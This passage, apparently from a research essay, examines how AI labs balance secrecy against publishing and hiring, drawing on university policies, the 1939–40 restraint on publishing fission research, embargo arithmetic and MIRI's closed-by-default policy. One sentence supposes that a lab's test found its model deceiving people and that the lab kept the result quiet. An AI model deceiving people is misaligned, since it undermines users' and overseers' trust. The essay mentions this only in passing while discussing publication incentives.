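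Publication seems to have been a minor issue in this dispute, because Facebook let its researchers publish. Jitendra Malik, who worked at both Facebook and Berkeley, told Axios that the company didn't hold back results that reflected badly on it. A joint post is much harder to manage when the company restricts papers, as Meta reportedly began to do in 2025. The contracts for these posts are rarely public, but university rules and ordinary employment terms suggest how they would work.

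Suppose Priya spends four days a week at a company with a closed-by-default policy and one at a university with rules like Stanford's.

| Priya's work | Whose publication policy applies | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training method she develops at the company | The company's | The university can't count it towards promotion |
| A paper with her students, paid for by a public grant | The university's | The company asks to check the paper for its secrets |
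| A student's project that uses the company's chips and code | Both | The company wants a longer delay than the university allows |
| An idea she has at the weekend | Whichever her contracts specify | Both employers claim it |

The last problem has reached the Supreme Court. In the late 1980s, a Stanford researcher named Mark Holodniy promised to assign his inventions to the university at a later date. He then signed a form at Cetus, a company he was visiting to learn a technique for copying DNA, that assigned his related inventions to Cetus immediately. The company's claim therefore took priority, and in 2011 the Court confirmed that federal funding hadn't automatically given Stanford the rights. That case was about patents, but a researcher with two employers could also sign conflicting confidentiality agreements.

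No contract can cover everything Priya knows. If one of her students plans to spend a year on a method that Priya's company has tried and abandoned, Priya can either warn the student and leak a secret, or keep quiet and let the student waste the year. She could refuse to supervise anyone whose topic is close to her company work, but those are the students who would learn most from her. As Yue (2023) points out in a study of dual-affiliated AI researchers, companies offer data, engineers and problems that academics might never otherwise come across. Secrecy makes it harder for Priya to share these benefits with her university.

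### A doctoral student on an internship

A doctoral student has less power to negotiate than a professor and needs publications more. When Priya's student Mei takes a summer internship at an AI lab, the lab employs her and its publication policy covers her work there. The university's policy applies again when she returns, but she needs the lab's permission to use her summer's work in her thesis.

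Stanford says that students shouldn't begin a thesis if there is "any substantial possibility" that it will become secret, and it won't award a degree for a secret thesis. Carnegie Mellon requires that students be told in writing, before they start restricted research, that the work can't earn them academic credit. The university gives a sponsor only 30 days to review a paper that a student needs for a degree, though it might allow six months for a professor's work.

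These protections mostly concern projects that the university runs. An internship is usually a contract between Mei and the lab, which her university may never see. If she plans a three-paper thesis and the lab blocks the paper from her internship, she may need another year to replace it.

An embargo can hurt a student intern even if her paper eventually comes out. Suppose she finishes it at the end of August, before her last year, and the lab holds it for six months. It will appear at the end of February, after many universities have chosen whom to interview. The earlier conference study found that an accepted paper helped the careers of students and postdocs most, so she has more to lose from the delay than her professor does. But if the internship leads to a job offer from the lab, she may no longer need the paper to get a job.

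Keeping the internship separate from the thesis avoids most of these problems. The MIT committee regarded students' summer jobs at organisations doing classified research as a professional activity, but insisted that their theses stay open. Mei would still have to avoid using the lab's secrets in her thesis, and only she and the lab would know whether she had used them.

### Who can join a classified project?

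A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, to trust someone with classified information. In the United States, only citizens are eligible, with limited exceptions. Investigators look into a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. This can take many months, and a frontier AI researcher with an offer from a company may not want to wait.

People with access to classified information also accept lifelong limits on what they may disclose, and many must submit their writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without submitting it. In 1980, the Supreme Court made him surrender his earnings from it, although the government hadn't claimed that the book contained classified information. A researcher who leaves a secret AI project may have similar obligations when she later writes about AI at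 a university. She should therefore want a larger pay premium to join the project than to join a company whose secrets will be out of date in two years.

Nationality limits would exclude many AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that only 45% of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in the United States. In a hypothetical group of 100 equally good researchers, 45 would have been born there, and another 25 might have become citizens. If 60 of those 70 could get a clearance, and half of the 60 were willing to do military work and accept lifelong review, a government project would have 30 candidates. Only the 45 comes from data. A company that wanted to hire 20 of the original 100 could choose the 20 who minded secrecy least. To hire 20, the government would need two-thirds of its candidates, including some who would want a lot of extra pay.

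The federal government's ordinary pay scale makes it hard to hire leading AI researchers. The General Schedule, which covers most of its professional staff, is capped below $200,000 a year. AI researchers in the top 1% of industry were earning almost ten times as much in 2021. The government could pay more through a contractor, as it does at several national laboratories, but money wouldn't persuade everyone. The Google employees who protested against the use of Gemini on classified military networks objected to the work itself.

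Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether frontier AI researchers would accept a clearance, lifelong review and a ban on publishing, so it is hard to say whether a classified project could hire 3% or 30% of them.

Some excellent researchers have accepted these conditions. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption that three researchers at MIT discovered independently in 1977. Their version, known as RSA, made them famous. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997. However, cryptographers in 1973 had few other employers to choose from, whereas AI researchers today have many. Secrecy also kept the idea from the rest of the world for only about four years.

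### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The best-known attempt to stop scientists from publishing began without any government order. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might power a bomb. In February 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists not publish such results.

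Enrico Fermi, Szilard's colleague at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to hold back. In March, the Columbia physicists sent two papers on the neutrons to the American journal *Physical Review* and asked it to delay them. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had made the same discovery and published it that month, then declined to join the agreement. Columbia now had little to gain from waiting, so its two papers came out in mid-April. A week later, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg told the German military that nuclear explosives might be possible.

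The second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the US National Research Council to which journal editors could send sensitive papers. If the committee advised against publication, the author was expected to withdraw the paper voluntarily. By summer, most of the important American journals were cooperating. That May, Louis Turner of Princeton had suggested in a letter to the *Physical Review* that ordinary uranium might yield a new element that could itself undergo fission. The journal held the letter until 1946.

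Fear made physicists more willing to cooperate in keeping fission research secret. Germany had conquered France by June 1940, and many fission researchers were refugees who knew the Nazis firsthand. Two members of Joliot-Curie's Paris group had escaped to Britain, which was keeping its own research secret. American physicists who withheld their results no longer had to expect the Paris group to publish similar ones within a week.

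The committee could also control most publication through a few journals, and it protected scientists' claims to their discoveries by having the journals record when each paper arrived. The journals could then print that date after the war. In terms of Heesen's model, scientists could hide an intermediate result without losing the credit if somebody else reached it later. They still lost the immediate recognition, but that was less of a disadvantage once their competitors for jobs had stopped publishing too.

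The early silence may have helped slow Germany down. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, because the German project had other problems.

The government soon took over the research, and secrecy became a condition of employment in what became the Manhattan Project. The project also employed non-citizens, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor in 1942. By then, most comparable jobs for nuclear physicists in America were also secret, so a physicist who refused to join usually couldn't do the same research openly elsewhere. But Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos,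 still leaked to the Soviet Union information that the journals had withheld.

An agreement on secrecy would be harder to reach among AI researchers than it was among fission researchers in 1940. Only a few dozen groups worked on fission then, and they feared the same enemy and expected the war to end. AI researchers work for rival companies in several countries and disagree about whether their results are dangerous. They can post papers online without an editor, and no one can tell them when the need for secrecy will end. AI companies also have to sell their models, so competitors can see that a new kind of model works long before they learn how, whereas outsiders couldn't be sure that an atomic bomb was possible until August 1945.

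Some of these differences would help a government that wanted secrecy. The leading AI companies already withhold their training methods, so the government wouldn't have to persuade them to stop publishing. Only a few employers have enough computing power to test methods at the largest scale, so a rule covering all of them would leave researchers with few comparable jobs where they could publish, much as the war did for physicists.

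### What Flyorov noticed

The missing fission papers were also a clue that the research had become secret. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and they announced it in the *Physical Review*. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses from foreign scientists. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to start its own project.

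Stalin's government ordered new work on uranium that September. Flyorov's letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports about an atomic bomb since 1941. But Flyorov had worked out the same secret from public journals.

Flyorov could infer secrecy from the missing papers because physicists had published so much before. Suppose a journal prints an average of four papers a month on a subject, arriving at random. The chance of seeing none in a month is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, and the chance of seeing none for three months is e⁻¹², or about one in 160,000. A reader who finds such a gap can be fairly sure that something has changed, but can't tell from the gap alone whether scientists have lost interest or stopped publishing their work. Flyorov could tell because the subject was too exciting for all of them to have abandoned it at once.

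A sudden gap in AI papers would be harder to interpret. If a company has never published its training methods, a rival learns nothing from another month without them. If it regularly publishes on, say, how models use memory, and its five specialists on that subject all stop at once, the rival may guess that they have found something. Unlike a complete ban, selective publishing can therefore show competitors which subject to investigate each time a new restriction is added. A lab could reduce this risk by withholding papers on many subjects, including ones it doesn't need to protect, but then it would have to refuse publication to more of its researchers.

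## How can a lab keep secrets and still hire?

A lab can usually keep some research secret without banning publication entirely. It can hold back only some results, delay papers, replace them with internal reports, announce what a system achieved without explaining how, or divide its staff into teams that publish and teams that don't. It can also pay researchers to accept a full ban. These policies differ in what information they protect and which recruits they put off.

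| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs in recruitment | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher pay with a full ban | Everything that papers would have disclosed | A premium that rises with the number of hires; some people refuse at any price | Staff leave after being paid, and take the methods with them |
| Selective publishing | The most valuable or dangerous methods | Little, except among people who work on those methods | A new gap in the lab's papers shows rivals where to look |
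| Embargo | A lead of limited length | Little, except among students and people in crowded fields | Rivals find the method before the delay ends |
| Internal papers and prizes | As much as a full ban | Less than a bare ban for established staff, but nearly as much for newcomers | Criticism is weaker, and any reader may leave |
| Results without methods | How the system works | Little for people who use the system, more for those who build it | Rivals learn that the goal is reachable |
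| Open and closed teams | The closed team's methods | A premium for the closed team only | Secrets spread between teams, or the open team loses its resources |

Pay only persuades people to accept a publication rule, so it doesn't protect secrets by itself. A lab can combine it with any of the other arrangements, and can pay less when the rule is mild. Selective publishing is the mildest rule for most staff. Firms already seem to favour it, since Ahmed found that they mainly published their less commercially valuable work.

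### What does a six-month embargo buy?

Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes generative AI papers for up to six months. The value of this delay depends on how quickly methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a developer whose methods are t years out of date needs g^t times as much computing to get the same results as one with the latest methods.

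If efficiency triples each year, a rival six months behind would have to spend about 1.7 times (√3) as much to get the same result. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the rival would have to spend about 2.4 times as much. A training run that costs $100 million with the latest methods would then cost the rival about $170 million in the first case and $240 million in the second.

These rates, however, combine many discoveries from across the field, while an embargoed paper usually contains one insight. If a trick saves a tenth of the computing, a rival without it would pay $111 million for what costs the lab $100 million. The lab would have to withhold about five such tricks to make its rivals pay 1.7 times as much, and eight or nine to make them pay 2.4 times as much.

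An embargo on all of a lab's papers delays only that lab's contribution to the field. If the lab produces a share s of the field's progress and everyone else publishes immediately, the embargo is worth g^(st). The share is measured on a logarithmic scale because improvements multiply. For a lab that produces a fifth of the progress, a six-month embargo is worth a factor of about 1.12 at the slower rate and 1.20 at the faster one. It is worth less if rivals discover some of the same methods independently.

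Another way to judge the delay is by how quickly other developers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap on its index of model capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose a lab finishes a paper on a new model the day it releases the model, then embargoes the paper for six months. An open-weight model would typically match the lab's model after four months, two months before the embargo ended. The paper could still help the open developer, which may have caught up by using more computing or a different method, but the lab would have little capability lead left to protect from that developer. Closed rivals may catch up even sooner.

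The gap is longer by some measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. In either case, a six-month embargo would end around or slightly before the time open models caught up. Labs also use their methods internally before they release a model, so their real lead is longer than release dates suggest.

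An embargo should require a much smaller raise in pay than a ban on publishing. If a researcher would want 20% more pay to publish nothing, and each of her papers helps her career for about three years, a six-month delay takes away a sixth of that benefit, so she might want about 3% more. If there is also a one-in-five chance that someone else publishes first and gets all the credit, she loses a third of the benefit on average and might want nearly 7% more.

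The lab could reduce that risk by giving her proof of when she finished. American physics journals did this in 1940 by recording when they received papers they were holding back. A lab could post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, for each embargoed paper. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone can check that it matches the paper once it is published. Other researchers might still give most of the credit to whoever published first.

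### Can a lab review and reward its own research?

A lab that wants to keep its research secret for longer can let researchers write reports for one another. Hertzmann expects this to produce worse research, and says that rewarding internal reports encourages careless ones. He argues that publishing forces authors to confront the awkward question or closely related paper they would rather ignore. Even a conference deadline helps, because without one a team can pursue a large problem for years and have nothing to show. He saw this at Interval Research, a company lab that closed after eight years and had told its staff to think at least ten years ahead.

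Hertzmann also doubts that colleagues would find the reports. An IBM researcher published the original paper on relational databases in 1970, but Hertzmann says nobody at IBM paid attention to it. Larry Ellison read it and founded Oracle. IBM then saw the opportunity and built a profitable database of its own. Hertzmann concludes that IBM profited only because it had published. He may be right, but the paper also gave IBM a strong competitor.

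A large AI lab can itself supply much of the review and reward that researchers get from publishing. It may employ more experts on training large models than any conference could find to referee a paper. They can read the code, rerun an experiment and ask about failures that the author would have left out of a public paper. Managers can set deadlines, reject weak reports and appoint reviewers from teams that have no stake in the result. They can also award prizes, promotions and shares for the best work.

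This answers the objection about criticism better than the one about credit. An internal prize impresses colleagues, but a young researcher also needs to impress her next employer. The lab could announce the winners without describing their work, but then rivals would know whom to recruit. Internal reviewers may also share their employer's blind spots, or hesitate to reject a project the chief executive likes. A start-up whose 20 people all work on one project would struggle to find an independent reviewer.

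Good internal review also exposes secrets to more people, who may later leave. The figures for 2025 implied that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's left each year. If ten people read a secret report and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 52% at Anthropic's rate and 91% at OpenAI's. With a hundred readers, it is almost certain at either lab. A manager can protect a method by showing it to fewer people, but then they are less likely to catch a mistake in it.

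### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, adopted a closed-by-default publication policy in 2018 although it had no product to protect. It worked on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described it as the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, but until 2016, Apple had banned its AI researchers from publishing.

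Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, explained the policy that November in *2018 update*. MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares feared that work on alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and thought it very hard to predict which ideas would do so. He thought a discovery about AI would be safe to share if it resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up. He contrasted this with probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the invention of systems that can.

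Soares also thought secrecy would improve the research, nearly the opposite of Hertzmann's view. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea among themselves before deciding whether it was safe to release. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, who in Soares's experience often misunderstood them. The evidence for these benefits was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's.

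He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, since sharing work had let it try out collaborations before hiring anyone. It would get less outside criticism, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that the policy had become workable partly because money was less scarce.

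MIRI tried to make up for the loss in recruitment by meeting candidates in person. It helped run workshops for computer scientists that lasted four and a half days, and that summer it had taken six interns and 30 fellows. It wanted programmers as good as Google's best, but didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. Many people who fit that description have no academic reputation to maintain, so they would give up little by not publishing. Soares also said MIRI's salaries were more flexible than people assumed, and he appealed to readers who wanted to improve humanity's chances of survival.

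Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them.

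That verdict was about the research. MIRI didn't say whether secrecy had helped or hurt, and it still kept most of its work private. In a later strategy update, MIRI repeated the verdict and put policy and public communication ahead of research, but again didn't assess its publication policy. If outside critics had been able to read the work, they might have found the problem sooner, or they might have misunderstood the work, as Soares expected. MIRI didn't report in either update how many candidates the publication policy had put off.

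The expected loss of funding did not stop MIRI in the short run. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. A few large donors can ask questions privately, which is harder for small donors. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* complained that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public. An employee replied that MIRI kept research closed by default, but that this wasn't why it published no complete list of its outputs and spending.

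Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision would at least generate data on its consequences. It produced little data that another lab could use, because no similar group was doing the same research openly.

### Publishing the answers and keeping the system

A lab can also publish what its AI produces without saying how it built the AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Willison (2026) wrote in *1st August 2026* that the results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. OpenAI said each problem cost under $2,000, but Willison noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, each result would have cost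 up to $100,000, counting the failed attempts.

OpenAI released far more that October, publishing 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The same model was behind OpenAI's claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI warned that results without these proofs could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers.

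Mathematics suits this kind of publication because a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If a lab announced that a new training method had halved its costs, nobody outside the lab could check the claim without knowing the method. Even in mathematics, readers need to know how many attempts failed to judge how good the system is, because 722 successes could come from 1,000 attempts or from 100,000.

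The manuscripts may help OpenAI hire mathematicians, who can see that they would get access to a remarkable tool and perhaps a public result. The researchers who trained the model gain less, although theirs is the knowledge OpenAI most needs to protect and they are the people rivals would most like to hire. They can say that they worked on the model, but an outsider can't tell from a proof about the zeta function who improved the training.

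Like the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's release of the 722 manuscripts showed competitors what was possible, but OpenAI presumably thought the publicity was worth it. Anyone can study the proofs or train a model on them, but they are a small addition to the mathematics already available, and they don't explain how the model was trained.

### Why labs publish safety research

Labs that hide their training methods often still publish safety research. A lab gains when its rivals avoid accidents, because a disaster at one company could harm the public and lead to regulation of all of them. Publishing safety research also gives away less of a lab's lead than publishing training methods would. It helps with recruiting too, because many safety researchers want every developer to use their findings, and secrecy would take away part of their reason for doing the work.

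Safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into successful chatbots. Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote an internal policy for this problem. The company considered it certain that some of its staff would work on projects with dangerous insights, because alignment research can reveal ways to make AI more capable. A lab that promises to publish safety research still has to decide which papers qualify, and managers who want to withhold a valuable result can say that it is really about capabilities.

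Labs may also withhold safety research. A company that reports its model deceived people in a test may get worse headlines than a rival that ran no test or kept its results quiet. A paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals until the company fixes the weakness. A lab might also keep a good safety technique to itself because reliable models sell better. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data, partly because what they learn from it gives them an advantage.

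Much safety research probably goes unpublished for more mundane reasons than secrecy. A modest result may not justify months of writing, and a team that has fixed a problem in the current model may have to start work on the next model. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases from deliberate withholding. Either way, researchers elsewhere may spend time and computing power on a problem that has already been solved.

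Labs could compromise by sharing research privately with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement for its members to share information about certain risks, but the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how much members must disclose or what happens if they don't. A trusted intermediary could also read a sensitive paper and pass on the parts that would make other models safer. The intermediary would need staff who understood the research well enough to identify those parts and who didn't then take jobs at one of the labs. Soares wanted MIRI to keep the option of sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups or with groups that took security seriously.

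These arrangements would do little for university researchers, who still couldn't read or check the work. But they could help a safety researcher's career more than an internal report does, because her readers at other labs are also her most likely future employers. A lab might hesitate to share her work for that reason. Each new recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a lab that finds its secret in a competitor's product may not know which recipient disclosed it.

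### Dividing the staff

A lab can reduce the cost of secrecy by limiting it to the people who need to know the secret. In the earlier invented example, a lab that hired six researchers for a wholly secret project paid an extra $1.2 million a year. If only two of the six worked on the secret methods and the rest could publish, the lab could give the closed jobs to the two who didn't mind secrecy and pay nothing extra. If four had to work in secret, it would have to pay those four 10% more, or $400,000 a year in total. In either case, it could also hire the person who would refuse a closed job at any salary for an open one.

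Candidates would have less reason to pretend to care about publishing, because anyone who said they did could join the open team at the ordinary salary. The lab would still have to make the closed jobs attractive in other ways if its best researchers all chose to publish. Carlini described a similar arrangement at Anthropic, in which safety teams publish and product teams mostly don't. MIRI also had some researchers publishing on the theory of agents while most of its work stayed private, and it warned readers that the public part was unrepresentative.

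The division is hardest to maintain when the open team studies the closed team's model. A safety researcher may need to know how the company trained a model to explain why it misbehaves, and her paper may be unconvincing if she has to leave that out. Withholding the details from her weakens the safety research, but sharing them means one more person could take the method to a rival.

People also move between teams. An open researcher who spends six months helping with a product launch may return with secrets that bear on her next paper, so the company has to review her work more strictly. And when computing power is scarce, managers may give it to the team that brings in money. The open researchers would still be free to publish, but they would have fewer results worth publishing. A rival with spare chips could then hire them without offering a better publication policy.
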